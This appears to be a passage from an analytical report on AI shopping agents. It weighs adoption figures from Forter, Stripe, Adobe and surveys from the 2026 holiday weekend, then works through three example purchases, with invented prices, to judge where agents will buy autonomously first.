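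#### What became of ChatGPT's checkout

OpenAI's Instant Checkout was an early attempt to let people buy inside a chatbot. Walmart planned to use it to let customers find and pay for products in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *"Agentic commerce" is Walmart's new way of letting ChatGPT pick out your groceries*.

ChatGPT still completes purchases, but it has lost its early lead. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts the orders that agents placed at online stores that use its fraud checks. From 23 to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of them, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%, down from 25% for ChatGPT over the preceding three months.

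ChatGPT checks out through a protocol, a standard connection that a store uses to give agents access to its checkout. Muse and Grok fill in the forms on the store's web pages, as a person would. The share of agents' orders on Forter's network that went through a protocol fell from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% in the week of 23 November.

The number of protocol orders grew even though their share of agent orders fell. Forter reported that total agent orders rose about 16-fold over roughly the same period, and a fifth of that total is nearly four times as many protocol orders as in early September. Orders from an agent that can use any store's website grew much faster because it doesn't have to wait for the store to build a connection. However, a store can still block such an agent, as Amazon did with Muse.

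### How much shoppers' agents bought

The first large test of consumer shopping agents was the busiest shopping weekend of the year, from Black Friday on 27 November to Cyber Monday on 30 November. Most of the published figures come from firms that sell shopping technology, and many of the figures count visits or advice.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that traffic from AI services to US retail sites on Cyber Monday was 91% higher than a year earlier. One in five shoppers began their shopping that week with AI, according to Salesforce data in The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). Adobe sells analytics software to retailers, and Salesforce sells them AI agents. The figures cover site visits and how shopping began, so a person may still have done all the buying.

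PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reported Walmart's finding that people who reach its site through AI agents are more likely to buy. Many have already made up their minds when they arrive. This is again evidence about consumers using agents for research, not for purchasing.

More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016% (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). On Forter's network, the average agent order was worth $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. If that ratio held across all Black Friday orders, agents would have handled about 0.036% of spending.

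Agents' share of payments through Stripe appears to be similar. Landymore reported that agents placed $20 million of orders through Stripe over the four days. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend in 2025, which would put the agents' share at 0.05%. The total was probably higher in 2026, which would make the share smaller.

Stripe instead emphasises growth, claiming, according to FinWave Japan, that agent spending had reached 115 times its 1 September level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. If the rate was only just above $1 billion, agents were spending about $24,000 a day on 1 September. Spending can easily multiply from such a low base, and the later rate was measured on a holiday weekend, so it overstates spending in an ordinary week. Still, Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, described agent buying as "a three-month-old technology"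 whose users seem to come back.

None of these figures separates orders the shopper approved from orders the agent placed alone. Forter counts orders the agent completes on the shopper's behalf, which can include orders the shopper confirmed first. The share of autonomous purchases must therefore be smaller than one in 6,150, but nobody has published how much smaller.

#### Intention and use

Far more people say they are willing to use agents than actually use them. In a YouGov poll cited by EMARKETER, 42% of US adults said they were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best price. No agent can guarantee that, so the question measures interest in the best price as much as trust in agents.

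Without the guarantee, the answers are less favourable. Wahba reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Even 23% is more than a thousand times the agents' share of Black Friday orders. The percentages measure different things, because someone who trusts an agent may use it only once a year, but surveys of intentions are a poor way to forecast orders in the next few months.

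### How much companies' agents bought

There is much less evidence about companies. In the July 2025 report by PYMNTS Intelligence, 15% of the executives surveyed were considering AI agents, most of them at an early stage of evaluation. The question covered agents for any kind of work, so the share considering a buying agent was probably lower. PYMNTS gave no sample size in its article. The survey also came 16 months before AWS released its buying agents, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

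G2's June 2026 survey is more recent, but it covered delays in buying software, which can give companies a reason to want an agent but don't show that any company uses one. In a good survey, procurement leaders would be asked how many purchases an agent completed last month and how many of those a person approved. If they were asked only whether they were exploring agents, even a company that had just watched one demonstration would say yes.

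AWS could answer the question from its own records, but its executives gave no count of purchases in the November interviews. Its count of searches is a poor guide to how many products agents buy. If agents make 300,000 searches a month, they buy 3,000 products if one search in 100 leads to a purchase, but only 30 if one in 10,000 does.

Amazon Business gives no count either. PYMNTS reported in November that Amazon wants companies to use agents to buy supplies within their spending rules, but this goal doesn't show that companies are doing so.

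Shoppers are thus ahead in the only completed orders that anyone has counted. Companies may not actually be behind, because their agents could be making thousands of small purchases that appear in no public figure. Some of the flights in Stripe's data may also have been business trips. But no adoption data supports the prediction that businesses will move sooner, so it still rests on its premises alone.

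### Three purchases

The premises give different results for different purchases. The prices in these examples are invented.

| | Exchange-rate data, $30 a month | Software for 500 people, $120,000 a year | Weekly groceries, $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do requirements decide? | Yes: currencies, format, frequency of updates | Partly; staff must also be willing to use it | Yes for staples, less so for fresh food |
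| Does a written limit cover it? | Yes, if the team has a budget for tools | No, the price is above most limits | Only if the shopper sets one |
| Does waiting cost much? | Yes, the developer's work stops | Less than a good negotiation saves | Hardly anything |
| Are billing and records ready? | Yes | Yes, but several departments must check them | Yes, through a card and a store account |
| Is it small and repeated? | Yes | No | Yes |
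| Likely first use of an agent | Buys alone under pre-authorisation | Prepares the order | Buys after a person confirms |

#### A developer's data service

A developer is building a page that shows prices in several currencies and needs current exchange rates. A data service charges one cent per request, and the page will make about 3,000 requests a month, for a total of about $30. If a manager spent $40 worth of time approving the purchase, the approval would cost more than the first month's data.

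All five premises hold here. The developer can check the rates against a second source and, if they are wrong, replace the service in an afternoon. A cap of 5,000 requests would limit a faulty program's spending to $50 a month.

If the developer also wanted a service that checks customers' addresses, the service would need a security review first, even at $30, because it would receive personal data.

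#### A contract for 500 people

Replacing a project management tool for 500 employees at $20 a month each would cost $120,000 a year. Nearly every objection to buying through an agent applies to this purchase. Staff in several departments have to agree on a product, and those who dislike it will go back to spreadsheets even if it meets the written requirements.

Speed is also worth less than it seems. If two more weeks of negotiation would get the company a 10% discount, it would save $12,000 a year. If each week of delay costs $2,000, an agent that accepted the list price on the first day would avoid $4,000 in delay costs but give up the larger saving.

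An agent could still do much of the preparation, such as collecting quotes, comparing terms and checking who uses the present tool. If it found that 80 of the 500 people never open the tool, the company could buy 420 accounts and save $19,200 a year. The agent wouldn't need permission to buy anything to find that saving. Contracts like this one will probably keep agents' share of business spending low for some time, even if agents soon place a large share of business orders.

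#### A household's groceries

Weekly groceries meet the fifth premise better than many business purchases do, because most of the basket is the same every week and few people enjoy entering routine items. An agent can now fill a grocery basket and pay if the retailer allows it, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). A Walmart customer could give an outside agent a $200 limit and let it buy $150 of groceries without asking for approval.

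A household would gain little from letting an agent buy without approval. Suppose the weekly order takes 40 minutes, and an agent reduces this to a two-minute check of the basket. Skipping the check would save only two more minutes, and the family could miss that the agent had chosen the wrong yoghurt or ordered food for a week when they are away.

If an agent orders the wrong yoghurt, a family loses a few dollars, but the wrong cereal could seriously harm a child with a nut allergy. A spending limit would not prevent that mistake. The family could let the agent reorder safe staples from a fixed list without approval and check anything new themselves, much as a company uses a list of approved products.

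Agents will probably buy exchange-rate data on their own before they buy a family's groceries, and groceries should come well before a 500-person contract. A company's largest purchases may therefore be among the last to move to agents.
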